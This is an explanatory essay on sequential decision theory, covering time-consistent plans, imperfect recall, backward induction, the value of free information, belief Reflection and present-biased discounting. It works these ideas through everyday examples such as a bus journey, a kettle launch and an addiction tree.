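# When a plan stays worth following: gaining information, losing it, and changing preferences in sequential decisions

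## Plans, decision points and the ways reasons can change

In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes several choices one after another, usually with chance events in between. The agent can plan beforehand what to do at each stage, then reconsider when it gets there. Much of the theory of these problems concerns whether a plan that was best when the agent made it is still best when the time comes to act on it and, if not, what has changed. Economists encountered this question when studying saving, game theorists when studying memory, and philosophers when studying addiction and other self-defeating conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses such conduct under the name "dynamic choice problems".

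### A journey with a weather report

Hanna has to cross town this afternoon to visit a friend. She can take a fast bus from outside her door, or walk for a quarter of an hour to a fork, where she can either take a path over the hill or catch a slow bus. The hill is lovely in dry weather and miserable in rain. On the way to the fork she passes a kiosk with a screen that shows the next hour's weather and is never wrong. At home she puts the chance of rain at 40 per cent.

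Decision theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree, which branches out from a single starting point. Hanna chooses which branch to follow at some points, called her decision points. At others the branch depends on chance, here the weather, and each branch has a probability. A complete path from the start to the tip of a branch is one way the afternoon can go, and each tip has a utility, a number for how good Hanna finds that outcome. In this example, the dry walk is worth 10 to her, the wet walk 0, the slow bus 5 and the fast bus from her door 7.

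The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to get these numbers, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method is to fix a number for the worst outcome and one for the best, then find the gamble between those two that the agent considers exactly as good as the outcome being measured. A 5 for the slow bus means that Hanna is indifferent between taking it and accepting an even chance of the dry walk or the wet one. Because the numbers come from gambles, it makes sense to average them. The expected utility of a course of action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability.

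Hanna can act only on differences that she can detect. If someone has switched the screen off, she is still at one of two points in the tree when she reaches the fork, one with rain coming and one without, but she cannot tell which. Decision points that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explain that the agent knows which information set it has reached and can form beliefs about where in the set it is, but cannot plan different actions for different points in the set. Hanna would still think rain 40 per cent likely. With the screen on, the two points at the fork are in separate information sets, each with one member.

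A plan is a rule that fixes an action for every information set. Game theorists call it a strategy. Unlike a plan in the everyday sense, it covers even the points that following it would keep the agent from reaching, so a plan that begins with the fast bus must still prescribe an action at the fork. With the screen on, Hanna has two possible actions at home, two at the fork after a report of rain, and two at the fork after a dry report, which makes eight plans. Four of them begin with the fast bus and lead to the same result, because Hanna never reaches the fork.

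| Plan | Utility if rain | Utility if dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast bus from the door | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Set out; slow bus if rain, hill if dry | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Set out; hill in any weather | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Set out; slow bus in any weather | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Set out; hill if rain, slow bus if dry | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The best plan is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. With the screen off, Hanna cannot follow that plan, because she cannot draw the distinction it depends on. Her best option is then the fast bus, which is worth 7.

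A table of this kind is the static form of the problem. Philosophers have argued over whether it describes the same problem as the tree, because in the table Hanna picks a whole row at once, while in the tree she chooses again at the fork. The row worth 8 is therefore available to her in the tree only if she will follow it when she reaches the fork.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1996), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, call the time before the problem begins the planning stage and the time at a decision point the action stage. Hanna is at the planning stage at breakfast and at the action stage when she reaches the fork. We can understand her as making a decision at the fork or as only carrying out the one she made at breakfast. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that both readings lead to the same conduct for an expected-utility maximiser with constant preferences and a perfect memory, so theorists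 long had no need to choose between them.

### What the agent still knows

The mathematician Harold Kuhn brought memory into the theory in 1953 with the condition of perfect recall, which holds when a player can remember "everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices at those moves". *Memory and perfect recall in extensive games* (Bonanno, 2004) quotes this definition and shows that the condition has two independent parts, memory of past knowledge and memory of past actions. Hanna could fail on either. She might read the report at the kiosk and forget what it said by the time she reaches the fork. Or she might have rung her friend that morning to agree a time, and be unable to remember whether she said five or six.

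Piccione and Rubinstein define perfect recall in terms of the agent's experience at a decision point, which is the sequence of information sets it has passed through and the actions it took there, up to and including the present set. A problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set come with the same experience. Otherwise it has imperfect recall, meaning that at some point the agent has forgotten something it once knew or did. In an extreme form, called absentmindedness, the agent can pass through the same information set twice without knowing it, like a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

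Suppose there is a taxi rank beside the kiosk, and the taxi is worth 4 to Hanna because it is expensive. She now has a choice to make while she has the report in front of her. If she walks on and then forgets the report, she has imperfect recall, because the two points at the fork are in one information set even though she reached them through different experiences, either "kiosk, report of rain" or "kiosk, dry report". If she knows she will forget, she can act on the report while she still has it, taking the taxi if it shows rain and otherwise walking on and over the hill. This plan is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6, compared with the 8 she could have with a good memory.

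Without the taxi rank, Hanna makes no choice at the kiosk, so the kiosk does not figure in her experience, and the tree is the same whether she forgot the report or the screen was off. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, raise a similar objection to the whole tradition. They argue that an information set records what a player knows at a given point, but does not separate the information that reached the player from what the player remembered. They would describe the flow of information in the rules of the game and put memory into a separate description of the player. Their example is chess. Two amateurs at a kitchen table see every move but must remember the earlier ones, while an online platform keeps a log that both players can consult. The moves and their visibility are the same, but only the kitchen-table players depend on their memories. Whether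 an agent has forgotten something depends on its past, so someone checking a plan cannot always tell from the tree alone.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that an agent with imperfect recall has no outside aid to memory, so Hanna may not write "rain" on her hand. If she could, she would again be able to tell the two decision points at the fork apart. The agent can also be an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein take from the mathematician John Isbell. For example, Hanna's employer might send one courier past the kiosk and another on from the fork, when the two cannot telephone each other.

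### When a plan needs a second look

According to a principle that Piccione and Rubinstein call quite minimal, someone who has chosen an optimal plan does not have to verify it at the time of action unless information or preferences have changed. The reasoning is that a choice of plan depends on what the agent believes and wants. If Hanna worked everything out correctly at breakfast, and her beliefs and preferences are the same when she reaches the fork, a second calculation would only repeat the first.

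The principle gives the conditions under which an agent may keep following a plan without re-examining it. A change in information or preferences gives the agent a reason to re-examine the plan, but it does not necessarily make the plan wrong to follow. When an agent seems to have a new reason at the action stage, we can therefore ask whether the agent has gained information, lost information, or changed preferences.

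An agent may come to value the outcomes differently. At breakfast Hanna valued the dry walk at 10 and the slow bus at 5. At the fork, with the climb in front of her and the bus pulling in, she may value the walk at 4. The economist Robert Strotz studied this kind of change in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will follow it even when everything turns out as expected, and answered that in general the person will not. He deliberately left risk and uncertainty out of his model. The spender never learns anything, so any departure from the plan must come from how the spender weighs nearer pleasures against later ones.

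Real cases are harder to classify than those in his model. If Hanna's knee starts to hurt on the way to the fork, her taste for the hill may have changed, or she may have learned something about her knee. One way to tell is to imagine telling her about the knee at breakfast. If she would have wanted the bus then, the new information explains why she wants it now. If she would still have chosen the hill at breakfast but wants the bus at the fork, her preferences have changed. Sometimes both will have happened.

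*Has the agent lost something it knew, or forgotten something it did?* This question came late, because game theory after Kuhn mostly left out imperfect recall, as Piccione and Rubinstein note at the start of their paper. They made the effect of forgetting on the agent's own plans a central subject of dispute, and they also produced the case that most strains their own principle. Their absentminded driver has constant preferences and seems to learn nothing on the road that was not certain beforehand, yet a calculation at the exit appears to favour a different plan. Aumann and colleagues replied that the considerations when planning and when acting do differ, but without any inconsistency. Whether having to act can itself be a new consideration is therefore still an open question, and the list of three may need a qualification or a defence.

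*Has the agent learned something?* The answer is nearly always yes, since hardly anyone reaches a decision point knowing nothing about what has happened on the way. A yes therefore tells us very little by itself, and we need to know whether the plan already included an instruction for what the agent has learned.

### Following a plan and abandoning it

Hanna's friend calls at breakfast and asks how she is coming. "On foot, probably," says Hanna, which is true, since she thinks the afternoon is more likely than not to be dry. At the kiosk the screen shows rain, and she takes the slow bus. She has not changed her plan in the sense used here, though most people would say she had. Her plan, the second row of the table, was to set out and then take the slow bus if it rained or the hill if it was dry. Her information changed, and so did her forecast of how she would travel, but her plan stayed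 the same. At the fork she still prefers to follow it, because she values the bus at 5 and a soaking at 0.

A plan fails when the agent reaches a decision point and prefers a different course from there on to the one the plan prescribes. If the screen shows dry weather instead, the plan prescribes the hill. But if Hanna now values the walk at 4 and the bus at 5, she prefers the bus, and the plan has failed. If she boards, she will be on the same slow bus from the same stop as in the rainy case, but this time she will have abandoned her plan.

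So Hanna's conduct alone does not reveal which has happened. The plan would fail even if she followed it exactly, walking up the hill out of stubbornness but preferring the bus the whole way. She might also board the bus absent-mindedly on a dry afternoon while still preferring to walk, and so depart from a plan that has nothing wrong with it. To tell these cases apart, one has to know what the plan prescribes at that point and what the agent prefers there.

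What the plan prescribes is often the harder of the two to establish, because people rarely state their plans in full. If Hanna had resolved only "to walk", it would be unclear whether taking the bus in the rain went against her resolution or fell under a condition too obvious to mention. The formal definition removes this doubt by requiring an action for every decision point in the tree, but it covers only the points that somebody thought to draw. If Hanna arrives at the fork to find that a landslip has closed the hill path and the bus drivers are on strike, no row of the table covers her situation, so she can neither follow her plan nor abandon it.

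## Checking a plan when the agent only learns

Hanna's screen is never wrong, so at the fork she only has to look up the right row of her table. Most information is less reliable, and an agent that receives it must update its beliefs before it can tell whether its plan still looks best. The agent considered here forgets nothing and wants the same things throughout.

### A launch and a survey

Ines runs a small company that has designed a new kettle, and she puts the probability that it will succeed at 0.4. Launching it is worth 10 to her if it succeeds and −6 if it fails, and dropping it is worth 0. If she had to decide today, she would launch, because the expected value of launching is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−6) = 0.4. But she can commission a free survey first. The survey comes back positive with probability 0.8 if the kettle will succeed and 0.3 if it will fail.

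Her plan is to commission the survey and launch only if the report is positive. The probability that the kettle gets a positive report and succeeds is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability that it gets a positive report and fails is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The plan is therefore worth 0.32 × 10 − 0.18 × 6 = 2.12.

To check the plan, Ines lists the three information sets it reaches: the start, the point after a positive report and the point after a negative one. At each, she updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, which replaces each probability with the probability conditional on what she has learned. After a positive report, for example, the probability of success is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. At each information set, she then compares the rest of the plan with everything else she could do from that point.

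| Report | Probability of the report | Probability of success after it | Value of launching | Value of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.64 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0.16 | −3.44 | 0 |

The plan prescribes the better action in both rows. At the start, the alternatives are launching at once (0.4), dropping the kettle (0), and the other three ways of responding to the survey: launching regardless of the result (0.4), never launching (0), and launching only after a negative report (−1.72). The plan's value of 2.12 is well above all of these, so it passes at all three information sets.

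### The formal condition

Piccione and Rubinstein state the test as a definition. Let X be an information set and h one of the decision points in it. Write μ(h) for the probability that the agent, on reaching X, gives to being at h, and p(z | h, b) for the probability of ending at outcome z if the agent is at h and follows plan b from there. The value of b at X is then

V(X, b) = Σₕ μ(h) Σ_z p(z | h, b) u(z),

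where u(z) is the utility of z. The plan b is time consistent if V(X, b) ≥ V(X, b′) for every alternative plan b′ and every information set X that b reaches with positive probability. The beliefs μ must fit the plan, which means that μ(h) is the probability of reaching h under b, divided by the sum of those probabilities over all the points in X. This is Bayes's rule, except where an agent can pass through the same information set twice.

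The definition compares whole plans for the rest of the problem, so it assumes the agent can commit now to its later actions. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that an agent that knows it may revise its plan again would be naive to count on this.

Philosophers often call the condition dynamic consistency. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, require only that a plan acceptable at one point stay acceptable at every later point it can lead to. They do not add the converse, that a plan unacceptable at first must stay unacceptable. Suppose an agent cannot rank a career in music against one in law. It can take up music now, or wait and then choose between law and music with a small fee. Waiting and then choosing music is a bad plan, since the agent could take up music now without the fee. Once it has waited, though, music with the fee is not worse than law, so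 the agent may reasonably choose music. This particular difficulty cannot arise for an expected-utility maximiser, because it assigns a number to every prospect.

### Why the best plan passes

With perfect recall, a plan is optimal at the planning stage exactly when it is time consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein call this result well known, and in their appendix they prove a version that covers some forgetful agents too. The main step is to split the plan's expected utility at an information set X that it reaches:

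W(b) = R(b) + P(X) × V(X, b).

R(b) is the total contribution from paths that miss X, and P(X) is the probability of reaching X. For Ines's plan and the positive report, this gives 0 + 0.5 × 4.24 = 2.12.

Suppose that b is optimal but that some other plan b′ is better at X. Let c be the plan that follows b′ at X and at every information set after it, and follows b everywhere else. Plan c has the same chance of reaching X as b, and the same results on paths that miss X. Its value is therefore R(b) + P(X) × V(X, b′), which is greater than W(b). But c was available at the planning stage, so b could not have been optimal.

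The argument uses each assumption. Perfect recall guarantees that c is a plan, because if Ines could forget the report before deciding, she could not change her action after one report without changing it after the other. Bayes's rule keeps the relative weights of the points in X from the planning stage and only scales them up to sum to one, which cannot change a ranking. Fixed preferences mean that the same u appears on both sides of the comparison.

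Expected utility matters because it makes the total a sum, so R(b) cancels when Ines compares two ways of continuing from X. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, illustrates this with an urn of amber, blue and green balls. An agent draws a ball and learns only whether it is green. If it is, the agent receives a prize x. Otherwise the agent bets on amber or blue, for a prize of 1. Before the draw, planning to bet on amber is worth P(amber) + P(green) × x, and planning to bet on blue is worth P(blue) + P(green) × x. The term with x is the same in both, so the agent ranks the bets by comparing P(amber) with P(blue), as it will after learning that the ball is not green. Siniscalchi connects this independence from x with the statistician Leonard Savage's postulate that a preference between two acts cannot depend on their outcomes in cases where those outcomes are the same.

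The converse is quicker to show. If the agent moves first, the starting point is an information set, and a plan that passes the test there is at least as good as any other plan for the whole problem. If chance moves first, the agent arrives at one of several initial information sets, and its plan doesn't affect the probability of reaching each one. Expected utility is then the sum of P(X) × V(X, b) over those sets, plus a constant for any paths on which the agent never acts. A plan that maximizes every term therefore maximizes the sum.

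### Working back from the end

Because the best plan will still look best later, Ines can find it by solving the later choices first. After a positive report she would launch, for 4.24, and after a negative one she would drop the kettle, for 0. Commissioning the survey is therefore worth 0.5 × 4.24 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.12, which she compares with the 0.4 from launching at once. This procedure, called backward induction, saves a lot of work in larger problems. Ten information sets with two actions each allow 1,024 plans, but backward induction needs ten comparisons.

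At each step Ines changes only one action and holds the later ones fixed. If no such change improves the plan, no combination of changes does either. Suppose every action in a plan is the best one given what the plan prescribes afterwards, and compare the plan with any rival. Putting the original action back into the rival at the last information set where the two differ cannot make the rival worse, because the plans agree after that point and the original action is the best one given what follows. Repeating this turns the rival into the original plan without ever lowering its value, so the rival cannot have been better. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property.

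The check has to include information sets that the plan does not reach. Suppose Ines's plan is to launch today, but to drop the kettle if she ever gets a survey report. If she changes only her first action, she commissions the survey and then drops the kettle whatever it shows, which is worth 0 instead of 0.4. The plan therefore seems fine if she checks only the information sets it reaches, although it is worth far less than 2.12. The mistake is the instruction to drop the kettle after a positive report, when launching would be worth 4.24. Backward induction finds this mistake immediately, and the test for time consistency also finds it because it compares whole plans at the start.

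Engineers use the same method, under the name of dynamic programming, for processes with many stages, such as managing a stock of goods. Let x be the stock at time t, u an order the manager could place, and w the demand that turns up. The lowest expected cost from t onwards is

Vₜ(x) = minᵤ E[ Lₜ(x, u, w) + Vₜ₊₁(x′) ],

where L is the cost at that stage and x′ the stock left for the next one. In *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) use this equation to show how much depends on what a plan takes into account. A fixed list of orders goes out of date as soon as the stock differs from the forecast, whereas a rule giving an order for every possible level of stock remains optimal. Even the rule can fail if the manager must also keep the probability of some final result, say an empty warehouse, below a limit. The limit concerns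 the whole range of ways the process might end, and the current stock does not contain enough information about that. The researchers recover consistency by letting the rule depend on more than the stock.

### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

The survey raised the value of Ines's position from 0.4 to 2.12. It could not have lowered it, by a theorem that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates the proof. Let P(s, e) be the probability that the world is in state s and the report is e, and let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s. If the agent chooses now, it must pick one act for all the reports that might have come:

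maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s).

If it waits, it picks an act for each report:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s).

The two lines differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over reports. The second can never be smaller, because the agent could always pick the same act after every report. In Ines's case, launching contributes 2.12 on the positive branch and −1.72 on the negative one, and dropping contributes 0 on each. If she chooses now, she must take both launch figures or neither, so she can get at most 0.4. If she waits, she can launch after a positive report and drop after a negative one, which gives her 2.12. The difference, 1.72, is the value of the information, and it is zero only when a single act is best after every report. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rates. It can do at least as well with a separate regime for each state as with one for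 the whole country, because it could choose the same regime everywhere.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". First, the information must be free, take no time and close off no opportunities. Second, getting it must not change the situation. In Skyrms's example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. Third, the agent must expect to respond well to what it learns. A person who always picks the worst act after careful updating has no reason to want the survey, and neither does a prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever it shows.

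*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a more technical list: priors that meet certain mathematical conditions, dynamic consistency, and independence between the agent's acts and the states. Independence often fails in games. If a rival sees Ines commission a survey and rushes out its own kettle, the survey has changed her chances of success. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) discusses how even free information can be unwelcome to an agent whose uncertainty cannot be represented by a single probability.

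Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious condition, that the possible reports do not overlap. Imagine a clock face with no markings and one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions. A glance tells you its position only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, the other a dollar if it is even. Before looking, you think each has a 50% chance of winning, so you decline both. If you look and the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even. You now think "even" has a two-thirds chance, buy that bet, and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you buy "odd" and lose in the same way, so looking is certain to cost you 60 cents even though the look itself is free.

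You could avoid the loss if you knew exactly what the glance had taught you, since only a hand at 53 leaves just 52, 53 and 54 open. Ahmed and Salow reply that perception may not give us that knowledge, and that a supposed platitude should not depend on whether it does. Their case also requires the glance to leave you equally confident in each open position. If it left you 80 per cent confident in the true one, you would expect to gain by looking. The equivalence proved above still holds, because the information sets of a decision tree never overlap, but such a tree may misdescribe someone glancing at a clock.

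### Expected future belief

Good's theorem has another proof, which shows more clearly what the theorem requires of the agent's beliefs. If success has probability p, launching is worth 16p − 6 to Ines. She launches when p is above 0.375, so the value of her best option is 0 up to that point and rises in a straight line after it. The survey moves her probability from 0.4 to either 0.64 or 0.16, with an average of 0.4. Since the graph of her best option's value bends upwards, spreading p out around the same average can raise the average value but cannot lower it. A survey that could only move her probability to 0.38 or 0.42 would be worth nothing, because she would launch in either case.

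Frank Ramsey drew such a curve in a note from the 1920s, published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making the agent certain of anything, as when Ines glimpses the report in bad light and is fairly sure that it was positive. Skyrms drops almost every assumption about how the learning happens and requires only that the agent now regard its future credences, or degrees of belief, as worth having.

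The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls a condition of this kind Reflection. As Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, formulates it, if Cr₀ is the agent's credence now and Cr₁ its credence later, then

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

The agent's present credence in A, conditional on its later believing A to degree r, is r. Its present credence therefore equals its expected future credence, as with Ines's 0.4. Briggs proves that this principle holds for an agent that knows its own credences and is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule on true evidence. The proof groups together all the reports that would bring the agent to credence r. A has probability r conditional on each of these reports, so it also has probability r conditional on the agent receiving any one of them.

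van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, shows what goes wrong without it. At six in the evening a forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain. You examine his methods and find that, whatever data come in overnight, his morning forecast will be below 20 per cent. Something is wrong with him, and you know it before a single new observation has arrived. Normally the evening forecast is the best available estimate of the morning one, but here his own procedures tell you to expect something lower. He would also lose money. In the evening he would think 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and in the morning he would sell it back for less than 20. Van Fraassen does not rest his case on such bets, and thinks the forecaster's professional standards are enough to condemn the procedure.

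If an agent can foresee that her belief will drift, then her present belief, the way she expects to update it, or both therefore need attention. Suppose Ines is sure that by Friday she will put success at 0.2 whatever the survey shows. She can already predict that a plan to launch on Friday will fail its check. If good evidence will lead her to 0.2, she should lower her credence today. Briggs applies this to a scientist at a small university who has just found what looks like strong support for a bold hypothesis. Scientists in her position usually come to doubt such findings within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs holds that she should take those doubts into account now, even though she doesn't yet have the evidence behind them.

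The principle does not apply if the agent expects her future belief to be a mistake. Briggs borrows the example of a drug that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you are about to take it gives you no reason to think you will fly. The principle also does not apply to an agent who expects to forget.

Reflection allows an agent to expect its beliefs to change, but not to expect them to rise or fall on average. Ines is certain that the survey will move her from 0.4, but she doesn't know which way. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes that one can look for evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it. Ines would therefore be mistaken to commission the survey to make herself more confident in the kettle, because she should expect her confidence to average 0.4 afterward.

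### How the report came about

An agent commonly produces this kind of drift by updating on the content of a report while ignoring how it came to receive that report. In a simple case from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone throws a fair die out of your sight and tells you either that the result is between one and four or that it is between three and six. The thrower must make the first announcement after a one or a two and the second after a five or a six, and picks one at random after a three or a four.

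Suppose you can bet on a three or a four after the announcement. The bet costs 4 and returns 10 if you win. Before the throw, your chance of winning is one third, so the bet is worth 10/3 − 4 ≈ −0.67, and you plan to refuse it. You then hear "between one and four". Two of the four remaining numbers win, so the bet now seems to be worth 5 − 4 = 1, and your plan to refuse it appears to have failed.

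But the other announcement would have led you to the same conclusion, so you could have predicted before the throw that your credence in a three or a four would go from one third to one half. This is the same fault as the forecaster's. The error is in treating the four remaining numbers as equally likely, when a one always leads to the announcement "between one and four" and a three leads to it only half the time. The probability of a winning number followed by this announcement is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the probability of the announcement is 1/2, so your chance of winning is still one third and refusing the bet is still right.

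The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A car is behind one of three doors. You pick the first, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If you only rule out the opened door, you will give your door a one-half chance of hiding the car, whichever door he opens. But if he always opens another door with a goat, and chooses at random when both hide goats, your door keeps its one-third chance and the remaining door has a two-thirds chance.

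Bayes's rule gives the right answer in both cases when the agent applies it to a fuller list of possibilities that includes what the speaker would have said in each state. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) calls this list the sophisticated space and the shorter one the naive space. Just crossing off states works when the report was equally likely in every state it leaves open, which statisticians call "coarsening at random". In the die example, no rule for choosing between the two announcements can meet this condition. The first announcement is certain after a one, so it would have to be certain after a three. By the same reasoning, the second would also have to be certain after a three, but the speaker can make only one of them.

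People often do not know how a report came about, and *Updating Probabilities* adds that the need for a fuller list may become clear only after the fact. Suppose the agency that Ines hired ran two independent surveys and had decided in advance to call the result positive if either was. A kettle that will succeed now gets a positive report with probability 0.96, and one that will fail gets it with probability 0.51. After that report, the probability of success is about 0.56, not the 0.64 it would be with a single survey, and launching is worth about 2.90, not 4.24. She should still launch, but if someone offers her 3.5 for the design that afternoon, she should sell. If she has not asked how many surveys there were, she will refuse the offer because she still values launching at 4.24.

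## Checking a plan when preferences change

Ines's plan passed its check partly because she valued success and failure the same before and after the survey. Suppose she commissions a single survey, the report is positive, and she abandons her plan by dropping the kettle. Her beliefs may have changed because she distrusts the report and puts the probability of success at only 0.3, which makes launching worth 16 × 0.3 − 6 = −1.2. Or she may accept the 0.64 she worked out beforehand, but her preferences have changed because she has come to dread failure and now values it at −20 instead of −6. Launching is then worth 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 20 = −0.8.

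### Holding the information fixed

As with Hanna's knee, we can find out whether Ines's preferences changed or only her information by giving the earlier Ines the later one's information. Comparing their rankings of the final outcomes isn't quite enough here, because both rank a success above dropping the kettle and dropping it above a failure. The later Ines considers a failure worse than the earlier one did, and this shows up only in gambles with stated odds. The earlier Ines would launch at any stated chance of success above 0.375, while the later one would launch only above two thirds. If she had only come to distrust the report, her threshold would have stayed the same.

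The outcomes also need a full description. Perhaps Ines dreads failure because she has found out that her brother put his savings into the company. In that case, she has learned a fact about the outcome "the kettle fails" that makes it worse than she realized.

Someone who would always take a small treat today over a bigger one tomorrow has, in a sense, the same preference every day. But plans concern particular days, and on Sunday this person may prefer Tuesday's bigger treat to Monday's smaller one, then on Monday prefer the smaller one. Strotz distinguishes two reasons for giving a future pleasure a certain weight. Someone might care about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, or because that day is a certain length of time away. Only the second reason changes as the date approaches, so it can change how the person ranks the same dated outcomes even though they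 have learned nothing.

### Discounting and the passage of time

Strotz models someone with a fixed stock to use up, like a man rationing his fresh water on an ocean voyage. At time τ, this person values a plan of consumption C by

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt.

Here u measures how good it is to consume the amount C(t) at time t, and it may depend on the date, as with the birthday. The discount function λ weights a pleasure by how far in the future it is. The best plan makes the weighted benefit of a little more water the same at every date, because otherwise the man could gain by moving a mouthful from one day to another.

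As the voyage goes on, τ increases and all the weights shift. The man will still want to follow his plan if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same. On day 0, days 2 and 3 have weights λ(2) and λ(3). On day 1 they have weights λ(1) and λ(2), and on day 2 they have λ(0) and λ(1). The ratios agree only if

λ(3)/λ(2) = λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0).

Each extra day of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number k, so that λ(d) = kᵈ for a delay of d days. Economists call this exponential discounting. Strotz proves that if the weight depends only on delay, no other form keeps plans stable. The result also holds for complicated tastes, including those that depend on past consumption, as long as the present date enters only through λ.

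Someone who discounts exponentially can be very impatient and still have a plan that passes its check. Suppose Omar can have a reward worth 10 on day 2 or one worth 15 on day 3. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, the two are worth 6.4 and 7.68 to him on day 0, and 10 and 12 on day 2, so he prefers to wait on both days. If the factor is 0.5, they are worth 2.5 and 1.875 on day 0, and 10 and 7.5 on day 2. His plan is then to take the smaller reward, and it passes the check because he still prefers that reward on day 2.

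Now suppose that Omar multiplies every later reward by 0.6, however long the delay. On days 0 and 1 the rewards are worth 6 and 9 to him, so he plans to wait for the larger one. On day 2 the smaller reward is available at once and worth its full 10, while the larger is still a day away and worth 9, so he now prefers the smaller one. He knew all along what the rewards were and when they would arrive, so his preferences between dated outcomes have changed. With this discount factor, the same thing happens for any smaller reward worth between 9 and 15.

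Economists describe Omar as present-biased. His preference reverses suddenly because his weights fall all at once. With a smoother discount function, the reversal can come before either reward is available. If he divides each reward by one plus the number of days he must wait, the earlier and later rewards are worth 3.33 and 3.75 on day 0, 5 and 5 on day 1, and 10 and 7.5 on day 2. Plotted over time, the two values cross on day 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experimental psychologists have found many such crossings in people and other animals.

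Strotz had only everyday evidence. The United States Army offered volunteers a furlough that started on the day they enlisted, and car dealers advertised that buyers would owe nothing for two months. He took these offers as signs that people want to begin their sacrifices later. The offers fit that explanation but do not establish it. A recruit might want to see his family before he leaves, and Strotz allows that people have other reasons to buy on credit. He also supposed that most people start out with a discount function like Omar's and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted exponentially. If he was right, someone who saves steadily may still have preferences that change over time.

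### The naive, the sophisticated and the resolute planner

The outcome depends on whether the agent foresees the change in her preferences and what she does about it. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond studied this using the example of a potential addict, which Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* sets out as a tree with two decision points. At the first, the agent can abstain from a drug or start taking it. If she starts, she reaches the second, where she can stop before the drug does any harm or continue and become an addict. Before starting, she ranks moderate use above abstaining and abstaining above addiction. Once she has started, she prefers addiction to stopping. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

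| Outcome | Utility before starting | Utility after starting |
|---|---|---|
| Start, then stop (moderate use) | 10 | 4 |
| Abstain | 6 | not available |
| Start, then continue (addiction) | 0 | 10 |

A naive planner, whom many economists call myopic, ignores that her preferences will change. She starts, intending to stop, and then continues. She ends up with the outcome she originally ranked last, although she took what seemed the best action each time. A sophisticated planner works backwards. She first uses the preferences she will have at the second point to predict that she will continue. She then compares the remaining options by her present preferences, which give 6 for abstaining and 0 for starting, and abstains. Strotz calls this the strategy of consistent planning. A resolute planner decides on moderate use, starts, and stops as planned, even though by then she would rather continue.

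No plan in this problem is time consistent. Moderate use fails the check at the second point, where continuing looks better. Both abstaining and addiction fail it at the first, where moderate use looks better than either. The previous proof that the best plan passes no longer applies, because it needed the same utilities at both points. Even so, *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* calls both the sophisticated and the resolute planner dynamically consistent, and the reason is that *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* asks only whether an agent later does what it planned to do. The two planners meet that condition in different ways. The sophisticated one chooses a plan that she will be willing to carry out, while the resolute one carries out a plan that she no longer prefers. (Whether it is rational to do so is a separate dispute.)

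The sophisticated planner's full plan is to abstain, but to continue if she ever starts. This plan passes a single-deviation check, which changes only the present action and holds the others fixed. If she changed only her first action, she would start and become an addict, which she now values at 0, compared with 6 for abstaining. Her plan never reaches the second decision point, but if she were there, she would value stopping at 4 and continuing at 10.

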